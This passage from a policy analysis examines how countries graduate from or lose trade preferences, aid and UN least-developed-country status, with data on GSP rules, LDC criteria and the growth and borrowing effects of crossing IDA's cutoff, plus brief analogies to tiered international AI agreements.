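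The EU's standard GSP cuts tariffs on most sensitive products by 3.5 percentage points, so if the ordinary tariff on the country's shoes is 8 per cent, the GSP rate is 4.5 per cent. Losing the preference would raise the annual duty on €1 billion of shoes from €45 million to €80 million, assuming sales did not change. The country's furniture and electronics would still enter at the preferential rate.

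Graduation by country would end the standard GSP for all the country's exports, including those of new industries that had never competed without it, if its income reached $4,600 and stayed in the upper-middle-income class for three years. Graduation by product removes the preference only from the industry that has succeeded, but it can do so while the country is still poor and its footwear workers may have few other jobs to go to.

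The share is also a weak measure of whether the industry still needs help. If the EU bought €20 billion of footwear from the whole world, the country would supply only 5 per cent of it. It would be the leading exporter among GSP countries but a minor competitor to China. It would not lose its preferences under the American 50 per cent test, which counts imports from everywhere, although particular types of shoe might exceed the dollar limit. A country can also cross the EU's limit without selling more. If it sold €800 million of footwear and the other beneficiaries' sales fell from €1.2 billion to €800 million, its share would rise from 40 to 50 per cent.

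Poorer countries would not necessarily gain from the country's removal either. LDCs pay no tariff on footwear, so their advantage over the country would grow from 4.5 to 8 percentage points. But the country would also lose its tariff advantage over China, which already pays the ordinary rate, so European buyers might switch to China rather than to an LDC.

The government might avoid losing its preferences by joining GSP+. Under the new rules, a country counts as vulnerable if its seven largest product sections make up more than 75 per cent of its exports to the EU that are covered by the standard GSP. A country that depended on footwear could well qualify. It would have to ratify 32 conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance, and commit to implementing them. In return, its footwear would enter the EU tariff-free, and the product limit would no longer apply.

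An AI agreement could use graduation by product to lift restrictions on one type of system at a time. For example, a state that showed it could supervise medical models might have the restrictions on them lifted, while limits remained on models that can find security flaws in software. But a market-share test would be a bad way to decide when to lift a restriction, because a state could pass it when its competitors fell behind, without improving its own safeguards.

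### Withdrawal as punishment

Belarus lost its EU tariff preferences in June 2007 because of how its government treated trade unions. An International Labour Organization (ILO) inquiry had found in 2004 that the government was violating workers' freedom of association, and EU governments decided in December 2006 to withdraw the preferences. Belarusian exports then faced higher tariffs, as a graduating country's would, but for reasons unrelated to the country's economic development.

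Under the new regulation, a withdrawal that punishes violations lasts until the reasons for it no longer apply. Myanmar lost its preferences in 1997 over forced labour and regained them in 2013 after political reforms. Belarus and Cambodia have not satisfied the EU, so the new regulation keeps the full withdrawal for Belarus and the partial one for Cambodia. The World Bank has since moved Belarus into the upper-middle-income class, so better treatment of trade unions would no longer be enough to restore its standard GSP preferences.

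Graduation and withdrawal also follow different procedures. Graduation relies on the World Bank's income classes or on import statistics, so a government can calculate in advance whether it will pass the threshold. To withdraw GSP+ preferences, the Commission must have a reasonable doubt that the country is keeping its commitments. The Commission publishes its grounds, gives the government up to three months to respond, and then has three months to decide. The government has to prove that it is complying. Judging whether a country respects the right to strike takes more interpretation than checking its income class, so the chance to respond matters more in a withdrawal.

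The new regulation also lets the EU withdraw preferences from a country that persistently fails to take back its own nationals whom EU states want to return. The Commission must first try other measures, including visa restrictions, and LDCs have an extra 24 months before the rule applies to them. A country could therefore lose its preferences without having become richer or more repressive.

### India and Turkey in 2019

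In March 2019 the Trump administration announced that it would remove India and Turkey from the American GSP. It said India had not assured the United States of "equitable and reasonable access" to its markets, one of the factors in the statute. Its official reason for removing Turkey was that the country had become too developed to need preferences, as shown by its rising income, falling poverty and more diverse exports. Turkey lost its preferences in May and India in June.

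India lost its preferences over a commercial dispute rather than through graduation. Its income was only about $2,000 per person, and the administration did not rely on India's development to justify removing the whole country. American dairy producers and medical device makers had petitioned for a review of India's preferences, complaining about its import rules and price controls. India was also the largest user of the scheme, with roughly $6 billion of duty-free exports a year. The competitive need limits already existed to remove successful products one by one, though exports on that scale might have supported an argument that Indian industries could compete without help.

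Turkey's case is harder to classify. Its income was between $10,000 and $11,000 per person, high enough to make the claim about its development plausible but below the high-income line of a little over $12,000, so the mandatory rule did not apply. The timing suggests another motive, because the administration opened its review in August 2018, after Turkey raised tariffs on American goods in retaliation for American tariffs on steel. The stated concern at that stage was market access. Argentina, which had a higher income than Turkey, kept its preferences.

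The official reason may still have been true, since a country can be fairly developed and in a trade dispute at the same time. But staying below the published income line did not guarantee that a country would keep its preferences. The problem could be worse in an AI agreement where graduation lifts restrictions, because an upper-tier state with similar discretion could present a trade dispute as a doubt about another state's safeguards and keep that state in the lower tier.

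### The WTO ruling of 2004

India had earlier won a WTO case, *EC – Tariff Preferences*, about how far an importer may favour some developing countries over others. The EU had given extra tariff cuts to 11 Latin American countries and Pakistan to help them fight drug production and trafficking. Pakistan competed with India in textiles. India argued that the Enabling Clause, the WTO rule permitting preferences, required them to be "non-discriminatory" and that the EU's list broke this condition.

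The panel that first heard the case largely agreed. It found that an importer generally had to give identical preferences to all developing countries in its scheme, although it could do more for LDCs and set limits on imports of especially competitive products. That reading would have left little room for special help to countries with particular problems.

In April 2004 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, rejected this strict reading but still ruled against the EU. It pointed out that the Enabling Clause requires preferences to respond to the "development, financial and trade needs" of developing countries, and that those needs vary. An importer may therefore treat developing countries differently if it gives the same treatment to all beneficiaries with the same need. It must judge that need by an objective standard, such as broad recognition in a WTO agreement or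 another international instrument, and the tariff cut must be able to help meet the need. The preferences also must not place unjustifiable burdens on other countries.

The EU's drug scheme failed because its list of 12 countries was closed. The regulation gave no criteria for choosing them, so another country with an equally serious drug problem had no way to join. It also gave no criteria for removing a country that no longer had such a problem. Without such criteria, the Appellate Body could not tell whether the EU was treating countries with the same need alike. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's fixed cut-off date creates a similar defect.

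The EU responded to the ruling in 2005 by creating GSP+, which any country can apply to join if it meets published conditions. The new regulation still reflects the ruling. The EU defends the income test on the grounds that richer countries do not share the "development, trade and financial needs" of poorer ones, and that including them could impose unjustifiable burdens on poorer countries. Using the World Bank's income classes also makes the EU's choices easier to defend, because the EU doesn't calculate the figures itself.

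The ruling did not decide whether any particular graduation threshold was lawful, and objective criteria can still be badly chosen. A 47 per cent market share is easy to verify, but setting the threshold at 47 per cent instead of 57 is a political judgement about who should benefit.

India's removal in 2019 would be difficult to defend by the same standard. Better access for American dairy exports is not one of India's development needs, and demanding it is hard to reconcile with a system meant to give preferences without equal concessions in return. No WTO panel has ruled on the removal. A ruling in India's favor might not have helped it much, because the United States has no obligation to offer a GSP scheme, and it stopped offering one to any country 19 months after removing India.

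## How does a country leave the UN list of least developed countries?

A country leaves the LDC list after it passes a statistical test at two consecutive reviews, three years apart, and three UN bodies then act on the result. No single government can take a country off the list, whereas the United States could remove India from its GSP on one president's decision. The process normally takes at least six years. By January 2025 only eight countries had completed it, according to the UN Committee for Development Policy's *The LDC category as of January 2025* (2025). The two most recent were Bhutan in 2023 and São Tomé and Príncipe in 2024.

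### The three criteria

The CDP scores countries on income, human assets and vulnerability. It measures income as GNI per capita, averaged over three years, and bases its income thresholds on the top of the World Bank's low-income class. For the 2024 review, it averaged that figure over 2020 to 2022 to set the threshold for entering the list at $1,088, then added 20 per cent to set the threshold for leaving at $1,306. The Bank adjusts its figure only for inflation, so these thresholds fall behind world incomes just as IDA's cutoff does.

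The human assets index (HAI) measures health and education. It has six indicators with equal weight:

- deaths of children under five
- stunting, meaning children who are very short for their age
- deaths of mothers in pregnancy and childbirth
- the share of young people who complete lower secondary school
- adult literacy
- the ratio of girls to boys who complete lower secondary school

These come in different units, so the CDP converts each one to a score between 0 and 100 by measuring where a country falls between a fixed worst value and a fixed best value. For child deaths, the worst value is 175 per 1,000 births and the best is 10. Cambodia's rate in the 2024 review was 23.7, so its score was 100 × (175 − 23.7) / (175 − 10), or 91.7. Its other scores ranged from 54.0 for school completion to 100 for the ratio of girls to boys. Its HAI, the average of all six scores, was 77.8, and a country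 needs at least 66 to pass.

An average can hide a serious weakness. Mozambique scored 89.8 for maternal deaths but only 1.0 for school completion, because about 11 per cent of its young people finish lower secondary school. The fixed limits can also hide progress. In Burundi, 56.5 per cent of young children are stunted, above the scale's worst value of 52.5, so the country could cut the rate by four percentage points without raising its score.

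The economic and environmental vulnerability index (EVI) measures a country's exposure to shocks that its government cannot control. A lower score is better, and a country needs 32 or below to pass. The index has eight indicators with equal weight:

- the share of farming, forestry and fishing in the economy
- remoteness from world markets
- dependence on a few export products or a few buyers
- swings in export earnings
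- the share of people living on low-lying coasts
- the share of people living in drylands
- swings in farm output
- the number of people harmed by disasters

The CDP bases some of these indicators on quite detailed assumptions. To measure remoteness, it calculates the average distance over which a country must trade to reach half of the world market. This is about 4,000 kilometres for both Bangladesh and Nepal. But Nepal is landlocked, which makes transport more expensive, and the CDP's adjustment for this adds about two points to Nepal's overall EVI, a difference that can matter to a country near the threshold.

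The index leaves out damage caused by bad policy. It also doesn't measure how well a country can cope with a shock, partly because the CDP thinks income and the HAI already cover the main factors.

### Two criteria out of three

To qualify for graduation, a country must meet at least two of the three thresholds at two successive reviews. The table shows the thresholds and some of the scores from the UN Committee for Development Policy's *The 2024 triennial review of the list of least developed countries* (2024).

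| | GNI per capita | HAI | EVI | Thresholds met for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level for entering | $1,088 or below | 60 or below | 36 or above | |
| Level for leaving | $1,306 or above | 66 or above | 32 or below | |
| Bangladesh | $2,684 | 77.5 | 21.9 | All three |
| Tuvalu | $6,830 | 92.9 | 50.8 | Income, HAI |
| Djibouti | $3,238 | 66.9 | 54.7 | Income, HAI |
| Comoros | $1,603 | 68.7 | 37.0 | Income, HAI |
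| Nepal | $1,300 | 76.3 | 29.7 | HAI, EVI |
| Rwanda | $843 | 66.8 | 28.2 | HAI, EVI |
| Zambia | $1,113 | 71.4 | 39.8 | HAI |
| Central African Republic | $473 | 29.4 | 34.2 | None |

Bangladesh passes easily. Its income was about twice the threshold, and its EVI was the best of all 45 LDCs. The country is known for floods and cyclones, but each indicator counts for only an eighth of the index, so even the worst possible score for coastal exposure adds just 12.5 points. LightCastle Partners' *Bangladesh's LDC Graduation* (2026) gives similar, more recent figures, with income of $2,921 against a threshold of $1,346, a human assets score of 79.4 and an EVI of 23.7. Bangladesh was due to leave on 24 November 2026, but in October the General Assembly gave it and Nepal three more years, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026).

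Tuvalu has the highest income and the highest HAI on the list, but its EVI is almost 19 points worse than the threshold. It still qualifies for graduation under the two-out-of-three rule. The CDP recommended its graduation in 2012, but Tuvalu is still on the list because the UN's Economic and Social Council has repeatedly put off a decision. The CDP accepts that Tuvalu will need help with climate change permanently, but argues that this help should come from outside the LDC system.

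The rule also lets a country qualify while it is still very poor. In 2024, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania met the other two thresholds for the first time, though Rwanda's income was well below even the level for entering the list. Nepal was eligible although its income was six dollars below the threshold for leaving.

The second review is meant to prevent countries from graduating on a temporary improvement. Zambia met the criteria in 2021, but its income then fell, and by 2024 it met only the human assets criterion. A country that fails a review has to start again, so Zambia cannot pass two reviews in a row before 2030.

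### Leaving on income alone

A country with a high enough income can qualify even if it fails both of the other tests, because in the CDP's view it has the money to deal with its own problems. The threshold for this used to be twice the ordinary one, or $2,444 in the 2021 review. In 2023 the CDP raised it to three times the ordinary one, and the 2024 review used $3,912. (Three times $1,306 is actually $3,918, the figure in the text of the CDP's handbook.)

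The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Review of the least developed country criteria* (2023) explains the change only briefly. After considering "experiences and concerns" about the rule, the committee decided to keep it for countries whose failure on the other criteria did not result from external structural factors, but to require a higher income. The committee gave no calculation to support setting the multiple at three.

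Angola's experience suggests one reason for caution about graduation on income alone. In the 2021 review, its income was $3,207, well above the income-only threshold, but its HAI was only 52, according to a UN country profile republished by DevelopmentAid (2021). Angola depends heavily on oil, and by the 2024 review its average income had fallen to $2,027. In its *Report on the twenty-sixth session* (2024), the UN Committee for Development Policy found that Angola no longer met the criteria and would have to qualify again. If the income-only threshold had been three times the ordinary income threshold, it would have been $3,666 in 2021, and Angola would not have passed that year.

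The change did not affect any country's eligibility in 2024. Bangladesh, Kiribati, Djibouti and Tuvalu were the four LDCs with incomes more than twice the ordinary threshold, and all four also passed on human assets, so they qualified without the income-only rule. The change could matter later for Djibouti, whose HAI is less than a point above the threshold. If its HAI fell below 66, Djibouti would still be eligible under the old multiple but not under the new one.

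### Why it is harder to leave than to enter

A country must meet all three criteria to enter the list, but it doesn't become eligible to leave as soon as it stops meeting one of them. It must meet the stricter graduation thresholds for two criteria at two reviews. The UN Committee for Development Policy says it designed this gap to stop countries moving in and out because of short-term changes. If status depended only on whether income per person was above $1,200, a country whose income moved between $1,150 and $1,250 could change status at every review, and importers and donors would have to change their treatment of it each time.

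On the 2024 scores, 18 of the 45 LDCs fell into this gap. They did not yet meet the criteria for leaving the list, but would not have qualified to enter it if they had been outside. Another 15 met the criteria for leaving, and only 12 would have qualified to enter.

The Central African Republic is one of the 18. It is among the poorest countries in the world and has the fourth-lowest HAI on the list, but its EVI of 34.2 is slightly too good for entry. Zambia is another, and a country outside the list with Zambia's scores could not join. Keeping the list stable therefore means that two countries in the same position can have different rights because of their history.

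The gap helps a country that wants to keep its benefits, but it would hurt states in the lower tier of an AI agreement where graduation lifted restrictions. A state under a cap on training would need stronger safeguards to escape the cap than another state needed to avoid it.

The UN Committee for Development Policy has fixed the thresholds for the human assets index and the economic and environmental vulnerability index at their 2012 levels. Before that, it set them at each review from the scores of a reference group of countries, so a country could improve and still miss them because others had improved too. Fixed thresholds give a government a stable target, which the EU's market-share limits for products under its Generalised Scheme of Preferences do not.

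### From the CDP to the General Assembly

Rwanda's case shows how long the process takes. If Rwanda meets the criteria again in 2027, the steps would be as follows:

1. **2024 to 2027:** UNCTAD studies Rwanda's vulnerabilities, the UN's economic department assesses what the country would lose, and the government gives its views.
2. **Early 2027:** The CDP recommends graduation or defers its decision to the 2030 review.
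3. **Mid-2027:** The Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 member states to which the CDP reports, endorses the recommendation or puts off its decision.
4. **Late 2027 or 2028:** The General Assembly takes note of the recommendation and sets a date for graduation.
5. **Late 2030 at the earliest:** Rwanda leaves the list after a preparatory period of at least three years.

The CDP does not have to recommend every country that passes the test. In 2024 five countries met the criteria for at least the second time in a row and were awaiting its decision. It recommended Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal, and deferred its decision on Myanmar and the Comoros.

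Myanmar met all three thresholds, as it had at the two previous reviews. But the CDP found that the data did not yet reflect the damage since the military takeover of 2021, and that the country had probably lost its earlier progress. This case is a strong argument for letting experts override a formula, because official statistics can be several years old by the time the CDP uses them.

The different outcomes for Djibouti and the Comoros are harder to explain from the scores. The Comoros had a higher HAI and was much less vulnerable, though its income was about half of Djibouti's. The year before, the CDP had said it would not recommend a highly vulnerable country unless it passed the other two tests by "sufficiently high margins". Djibouti had the second-worst EVI on the list, and the CDP described its HAI margin as small.

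However, Djibouti's government was strongly committed to graduation and asked for five years to prepare, while the government of the Comoros confirmed the CDP's doubts about whether the country's progress would last. The CDP also cited the effect of global crises on the Comoros, so the government's view may not have been decisive. But a finance minister looking only at the scores would probably have predicted the opposite result.

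The CDP has since made its part of the process more predictable. From the 2027 review, it will recommend any country that passes twice for graduation unless it sees a significant risk that the country will soon fall back. It will normally consider a deferral only if the government asks for one in writing (UN Committee for Development Policy, *Reviewing the framework for graduation from the least developed country category*, 2025).

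### What a government can block

A government can refuse to join the list, as Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe did, but the General Assembly can remove a country over its objections. This rule is sensible where graduation takes benefits away, because a country could otherwise keep them for as long as it liked.

A government still has several chances to slow the process. It can ask the CDP for a deferral, although the CDP must also find that the country's progress is at risk. It can then lobby members of the Economic and Social Council, which has postponed decisions to a later session when its members failed to reach a consensus, without sending the question back to the CDP. The procedure doesn't limit how long these delays can continue, and the CDP has asked the General Assembly for guidance on them. Although the rules give a country no veto over its own graduation, a few sympathetic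 governments on the Council may therefore be able to block it on the country's behalf.

The Council can also delay a country that seems willing to graduate. The CDP recommended Cambodia, Senegal and Djibouti at the same meeting. By January 2025, Cambodia and Senegal had graduation dates in 2029, but Djibouti was still waiting for the Council's decision, as were Kiribati and Tuvalu.

After the General Assembly sets a date, a government can ask for more time. Bangladesh's request in 2026 went through the same three bodies. The CDP recommended approval, and the Council passed the request to the General Assembly in July, according to The Daily Star's *UN body refers Bangladesh's 3-year LDC extension request to General Assembly*. The Financial Express' *UN committee positive on Bangladesh's request to defer LDC graduation* reports that the CDP supported the request despite seeing a very low risk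 of Bangladesh falling back below the thresholds.

### What the status gives a country

Importers and donors set their own benefits for LDCs, so the General Assembly's decision does not itself raise a tariff or cancel a loan. Many also use tests other than LDC status. In 2024 the World Bank classed 20 of the 45 LDCs as lower-middle-income and one as upper-middle-income. Gavi, an international fund for vaccines, applied its own income limit of $1,810. If Tuvalu left the LDC list, it could still borrow from IDA under the exception for small economies.

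An AI agreement could divide responsibility in a similar way. An international body might assign each state to a tier, while each country that exports advanced chips decides what to sell to states in that tier. A state could then qualify for a higher tier and move up, but still be unable to buy the chips because no country would sell them to it.

The CDP considers trade preferences, especially the right to export without tariffs or quotas, the most important benefit for LDCs. But many LDCs produce too little for export to make full use of them. São Tomé and Príncipe expected to lose so little from graduation that its government first examined whether it needed a transition plan. Cambodia has used its preferences heavily, and the CDP judged that it would need unusually extensive preparations to compete without them.

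## What does a country lose when it crosses the line?

A country whose income passes IDA's cutoff loses money from IDA and usually a larger sum from other donors, although IDA's rule doesn't bind most of them. Researchers mostly study this crossing because it depends on a published number. It can come many years before the country leaves IDA. The graduation date is less useful for research because the World Bank bases it partly on how well the economy is doing, so any later slowdown might have the same causes as the decision to graduate the country.

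The evidence on trade is thinner. Some of it measures what exporters lost after a preference ended, but the main figure for countries leaving the LDC list is a projection.

### How much aid disappears

*The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) follows 35 countries whose incomes rose past IDA's cutoff between 1987 and 2010. It estimates that crossing the line reduced aid as a share of GNI by about 59 per cent on average. The study groups the years into three-year periods, roughly matching IDA's replenishments, and measures the effect from the period after the crossing onwards, because donors need time to change their budgets.

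The table shows the fall by donor. The Development Assistance Committee is a group of mostly rich donor governments within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| Donors | Share of all aid to the 35 countries | Fall in aid relative to GNI after crossing |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | 9% | 92% |
| Governments in the Development Assistance Committee | 67% | 62% |
| Other international agencies | 23% | 53% |
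| Other governments | 2% | 89%, not statistically significant |
| All donors | 100% | 59% |

IDA made the deepest cuts, but it supplied so little of the aid that its withdrawal alone could not have reduced the total by much more than a tenth. The estimate for IDA is also imprecise, which is unsurprising because the sample includes three small islands with a standing exception and four countries (Peru, Syria, Turkmenistan and Ukraine) that IDA did not lend to in those years.

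The 59 per cent figure comes from a regression that compares each country with its own past and allows for its income, its population and worldwide trends. In the raw data, aid fell by less, from an average of 8.5 per cent of GNI up to and including the period of the crossing to 7.4 per cent afterwards. Those two averages also reflect different mixes of countries, because one that crossed early, such as Kiribati in 1988, counts mostly towards the second.

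Two other studies of the same line found much smaller falls in aid. *Income Thresholds and Aid Responses* (Knack, Xu and Zou 2013), a conference draft by three of the same researchers, estimates that total aid drops by roughly 20 per cent. *Beyond Foreign Aid* (Ahuja and Cheng 2026), a draft paper on how governments replace lost aid, estimates a fall of about 24 per cent in the aid-to-GNI ratio.

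The estimates differ partly because the studies covered different countries. Both drafts included countries that stayed below the line throughout, which Galiani and colleagues left out. The 2013 draft also counted countries that fell back below the line, and donors may respond less to a fall than to a rise. For a country with a GNI of $10 billion and aid worth 9 per cent of it, the estimates imply a loss of between $180 million and $530 million a year. All three studies find that aid falls, but the range is too wide for a finance minister to base a budget on.

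### What the lost aid does to growth

Economists have argued for decades about whether aid makes countries grow faster. Comparing countries that get a lot of aid with countries that get little will not settle the question, because donors often give more to countries in trouble, so aid can coincide with slow growth even where it helps. Researchers therefore look for an instrumental variable, meaning an event that changes how much aid a country receives and affects its growth only through that aid.

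Galiani and colleagues used the crossing of IDA's income cutoff as that event. The World Bank set the cutoff to ration money, so there is no reason for an economy to change when its income per person rises just past it. If growth then slows, and the crossing affects growth only through aid, the slowdown shows how much the lost aid had contributed.

The study first estimates how far aid falls after a crossing, which gives the 59 per cent. It then estimates how growth in the following three years responds to that fall. A 1 per cent rise in the ratio of aid to GNI raised annual growth per person by about 0.031 percentage points. Aid averaged 9 per cent of GNI at the time of crossing, so an extra percentage point of GNI was an increase of about 11 per cent in aid. Multiplying 11 by 0.031 gives the study's main result, that an extra percentage point of GNI in aid adds about 0.35 percentage points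 to annual growth per person.

Galiani and colleagues estimate that crossing the line lowered growth by about 2.4 percentage points a year two periods later, a very large loss for countries whose income per person grew by 2.9 per cent a year on average. These countries grew faster on average after crossing than before, because developing countries in general did better in the later years of the study. Galiani and colleagues claim that the countries that crossed would have grown faster still if donors had stayed.

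Investment is the most likely link between aid and growth. The researchers estimate that these economies had about two dollars of physical capital for every dollar of annual output. At that ratio, investing an extra one per cent of GDP in roads, machines and buildings would raise growth by about half a point. They also estimate that a point of aid raised investment by 0.54 points of GDP, which would add 0.27 points of growth and explain most of the 0.35-point rise associated with aid. But the investment estimate was mostly not statistically significant, so this account of how aid works is plausible but unproven.

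### Could something else explain the slowdown?

A country might cross the line because of temporary luck, such as a high price for its main export. When the price fell, growth would slow whether or not donors had left, and anyone using this method would wrongly attribute the slowdown to the loss of aid. Galiani and colleagues tested for this problem in several ways.

The estimated effect of aid on growth held when the researchers allowed for growth in the previous one or two periods, which should have weakened it if temporary booms explained the result. They also predicted when each country would have crossed the line from the income paths of similar countries among 130 others, so that a country's own luck could not influence the date. The predicted period differed from the real one for 10 of the 35 countries, but using the predictions made the estimated effect slightly larger. The researchers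 found no significant change after crossing in political rights, inflation, financial crises or the World Bank's ratings of policy, any of which might have affected growth separately. Crossing a false line set at half the real cutoff had no significant effect on aid.

These tests make the temporary-boom explanation less likely, but the sample has other weaknesses. Fourteen of the 35 countries crossed in the last two periods, too late for the study to observe what followed. The estimate therefore depends on the other 21, which include China, Equatorial Guinea after its oil discoveries, and Bosnia and Herzegovina shortly after its war. Leaving out the late crossers made the estimated effect larger, but it is hard to estimate precisely from 21 such varied countries.

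The formula also measures aid in proportional terms, so it implies that halving aid slows growth by the same amount whether aid is 10 per cent of income or 0.1 per cent, which is hard to believe of China. Galiani and colleagues chose this form because earlier work suggested that each extra dollar of aid has less effect than the one before. When they measured aid in percentage points instead, the effect rose from 0.35 to 0.57 points of growth, but it was only marginally significant.

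Both figures are higher than those in earlier research, which mostly found that a point of aid added 0.1 to 0.2 points of growth. Galiani and colleagues suggest that errors in aid statistics made the earlier estimates too low. They also suggest that losing aid may do more harm than gaining it does good, because a government has to abandon projects and rearrange its budget. In that case, the study would be a poor guide to what new aid achieves, but a better guide to the harm graduation does.

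Dreher and Lohmann (2015) objected in *Aid and Growth at the Regional Level* that crossing the line could be related to growth for reasons other than aid, so they compared regions within countries. If aid raises growth, a cut in aid after a crossing should slow growth more in regions that regularly receive World Bank projects than in regions that rarely do. They used the brightness of lights at night to measure economic activity in almost 8,400 small regions in 21 countries between 2000 and 2011, and found no effect of aid on growth.

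This result weakens confidence in the 0.35 but does not overturn it. Dreher and Lohmann counted only World Bank projects that they could tie to a place. That leaves out money paid into national budgets and aid from other donors, who account for most of the loss after a crossing. More than three-quarters of the projects also covered several large regions, and the records did not show how the money was divided, so the researchers had to allocate it by population. On the evidence so far, a sharp loss of aid probably slows growth for some years in countries that depend on it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

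### Why donors leave together

*Interactions among donors' aid allocations* (Knack, Xu and Zou, 2014) found that aid from other donor governments usually falls significantly after a country crosses the line, rather than rising to fill the gap that IDA leaves. These donors responded to which side of the line the country was on, not to how much IDA paid out, which suggests that they use the line as a convenient sign of who needs help.

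The African and Asian Development Banks formally use IDA's cutoff in their own eligibility rules. Other donors seem to follow it by habit or for lack of a better measure. In their 2013 draft, Knack and colleagues also tested the World Bank's general line between low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Crossing that line made no difference to aid once they accounted for IDA's cutoff, even though the two lines are close together. Donors apparently follow the line the Bank itself uses to allocate money.

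The same draft found large differences between donors. Japan and Italy gave much less to countries above the line. American aid showed no relation to the line, which fits the common view that the United States gives aid largely for strategic and commercial reasons. Germany gave more to countries that had crossed the line, perhaps to make up for cuts by others. Results for single donors are less reliable than those for the whole group, but they suggest that a country's loss depends partly on who its donors are.

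Graduation from the vaccine fund Gavi is a test of whether this happens outside the World Bank. *Strategic donor behaviour and country vulnerability in health aid transitions* (Mao, McDade and colleagues, 2023) examined aid from 17 governments to 77 countries that were or had been eligible for Gavi's support, from 2009 to 2018. After a country graduated from Gavi, the average donor government gave it $3.1 million a year less in total, including $0.6 million less for health. If all 17 cut by the average, the country would lose about $53 million a year in addition to Gavi's own money. The difference was larger five years after graduation than one year after.

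Mao and colleagues expected donors to spare countries in which they had a strategic interest from aid cuts, and found weak evidence of this for former colonies. A donor's total aid to its own former colonies fell very little after they left Gavi. But this exception was not statistically significant for health aid, or when the researchers considered colonial ties together with trade, migration, distance and military assistance.

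The Gavi study is also weaker than the IDA studies as evidence that one donor's exit causes another's. Knack and colleagues compared each country with itself before and after it crossed the line. Mao and colleagues controlled for differences between donors and years, but not for all lasting differences between recipients, so the countries that graduated may have been ones that donors had always favoured less. Donors may also have been responding to the same rise in income as Gavi. Whether donors copy one another or decide separately, several of a health ministry's sources of money still shrink at about the same time.

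An AI agreement could produce the same kind of copying. If an international body moved a state to a higher tier, chip exporters, cloud companies and other governments might drop their own restrictions without checking the state themselves. The state would welcome that, but a mistake by one team of inspectors would then affect every rule that relied on the tier. Lifting a safety restriction too early could harm everyone else, whereas graduating from aid too early mainly harms the country that graduates.

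### What governments use instead of aid

Ahuja and Cheng used the crossing of IDA's cutoff to test how governments replace lost aid, and found that they turn mainly to the bond market. Governments can also cut spending, raise taxes or borrow from other lenders. Donors generally hope for higher taxes, and much of the public debate has been about Chinese loans.

They explain this by politicians' desire to stay in office. Voters notice a new tax at once but rarely follow how a government borrows. Loans from the IBRD and similar lenders are fairly cheap but take a long time to negotiate and come with conditions. Chinese lenders are faster and set fewer policy conditions, though they may require Chinese labour or secrecy about the terms. A bond sale can raise a large sum within weeks, and the government can spend it as it likes. Bonds are usually the most expensive of the four options, but later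 governments bear much of the cost.

In the year after a country crossed the line, its bond sales were higher by about 1.2 per cent of GDP. Ahuja and Cheng found no significant change in taxes or Chinese loans. Other official loans rose slightly in dollars but not as a share of GDP.

The finding on bonds is stronger than the finding that nothing else changed. Ahuja and Cheng had more than 2,800 annual observations for bonds but only about 1,200 for taxes and for Chinese loans. Their margins of error include rises of up to 1.8 per cent of GDP in either, more than the estimated rise in bonds. The estimate for other official loans is much more precise and rules out a rise of that size. The bond result was in the same direction but weaker when they looked only at countries with incomes close to the line.

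The method would fail if investors saw the crossing as good news and therefore offered more credit. Ahuja and Cheng found no sign that credit ratings or bond interest rates responded to it. When American interest rates were high and investors had less reason to buy poor countries' bonds, governments relied more on domestic bonds, and there was some evidence that they also raised taxes and borrowed more from China.

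Ghana crossed the line around 2010, after it revised its national accounts and discovered oil, but neither the government nor its donors had a plan for what would follow. Total aid fell from nearly 6 per cent of GNI in 2010 to 3.2 per cent in 2016. British aid fell from £86.5 million in 2011 to £56.4 million in 2017, and Denmark decided to end its aid by 2020.

Ghana's government tried several replacements. China Development Bank committed $3 billion in 2011, but Chinese commitments then averaged less than $300 million a year. Tax revenue rose from 13.4 to 15.4 per cent of GDP by 2012, fell to 10.7 per cent the following year, and then stayed around 12 per cent. Bond sales exceeded 10 per cent of GDP between 2012 and 2017. In December 2022 Ghana stopped paying its foreign creditors, and five months later it obtained a $3 billion rescue from the International Monetary Fund.

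Losing aid was only one cause of Ghana's crisis. Ghana had already sold its first international bond in 2007, after debt relief gave it room to borrow. It later suffered from low oil prices and from spending promises made in close elections. Vietnam planned its move away from aid, attracted far more foreign investment, and avoided a similar rush to borrow through foreign bonds. Comparing two countries can't show how much of the difference came from Vietnam's planning.

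These findings complicate one argument for stricter graduation. Mathiasen and colleagues cited bond sales by Benin and Honduras as a sign that the World Bank underrates the two countries' creditworthiness. But if governments sell bonds because aid has fallen, the sales may reflect a need for money as much as an ability to repay it. Similarly, a state that moves up an AI tier and loses subsidised computing time might turn to the supplier that can deliver fastest, even if another has better security.

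### Borrowing for schools and clinics

Graduation can also change what a government borrows for. A toll road produces income that can help repay a loan, while a primary school produces benefits over decades but no revenue. When loans become more expensive, a finance ministry may borrow for the road and leave the school to the ordinary budget.

Gatti and Mohpal (2019), in *Investing in Human Capital*, looked for this pattern in World Bank loans between 1988 and 2015. Unlike the studies of the income line, they examined graduation itself, comparing each country's borrowing before and after it graduated. They also allowed for events that affected all countries in a given year.

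After graduation, a country was 27 per cent less likely to take any World Bank loan in a given year, but about 60 per cent less likely to take one for education, health or social protection. Its total borrowing from the Bank fell by 48 per cent, and its borrowing for those three fields fell by 58 per cent. The three fields' share of its loans fell by 6.9 percentage points, or nearly a third.

Part of this fall may come from how loans are labelled. IBRD borrowers receive more than half of their loans as general budget support, compared with about a fifth for IDA borrowers, and these loans can accompany reforms in schools or hospitals. When Gatti and Mohpal counted the education, health and social protection parts of all loans, whichever department managed them, the fall in the share was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

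Gatti and Mohpal call their results correlations because the Bank doesn't choose graduates at random and they could not measure how much it was willing to lend to each one. Their data also cover only World Bank loans, so they can't show whether graduates spent less on schools and clinics. A government might pay for these from taxes and use its remaining loans for roads. Spending on clinics is more likely to fall where health donors leave at the same time, as Mao and colleagues fear, because the government then has to replace both grants and cheap loans.

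The pattern has also changed over time. Countries that graduated before 1988 borrowed more from the Bank afterwards, though their loans for education, health and social protection grew more slowly than the rest. IDA was much smaller then, so leaving it for the IBRD could give a country access to more money, which would reduce the harm of losing IDA's cheap loans.

### Lost exports

When a country loses a tariff preference, someone has to pay the higher duty on goods that still sell, and some buyers switch to other suppliers. The footwear exporter in the earlier example would face an extra €35 million in duty if it kept all its sales. Studies of past withdrawals can show whether that is realistic.

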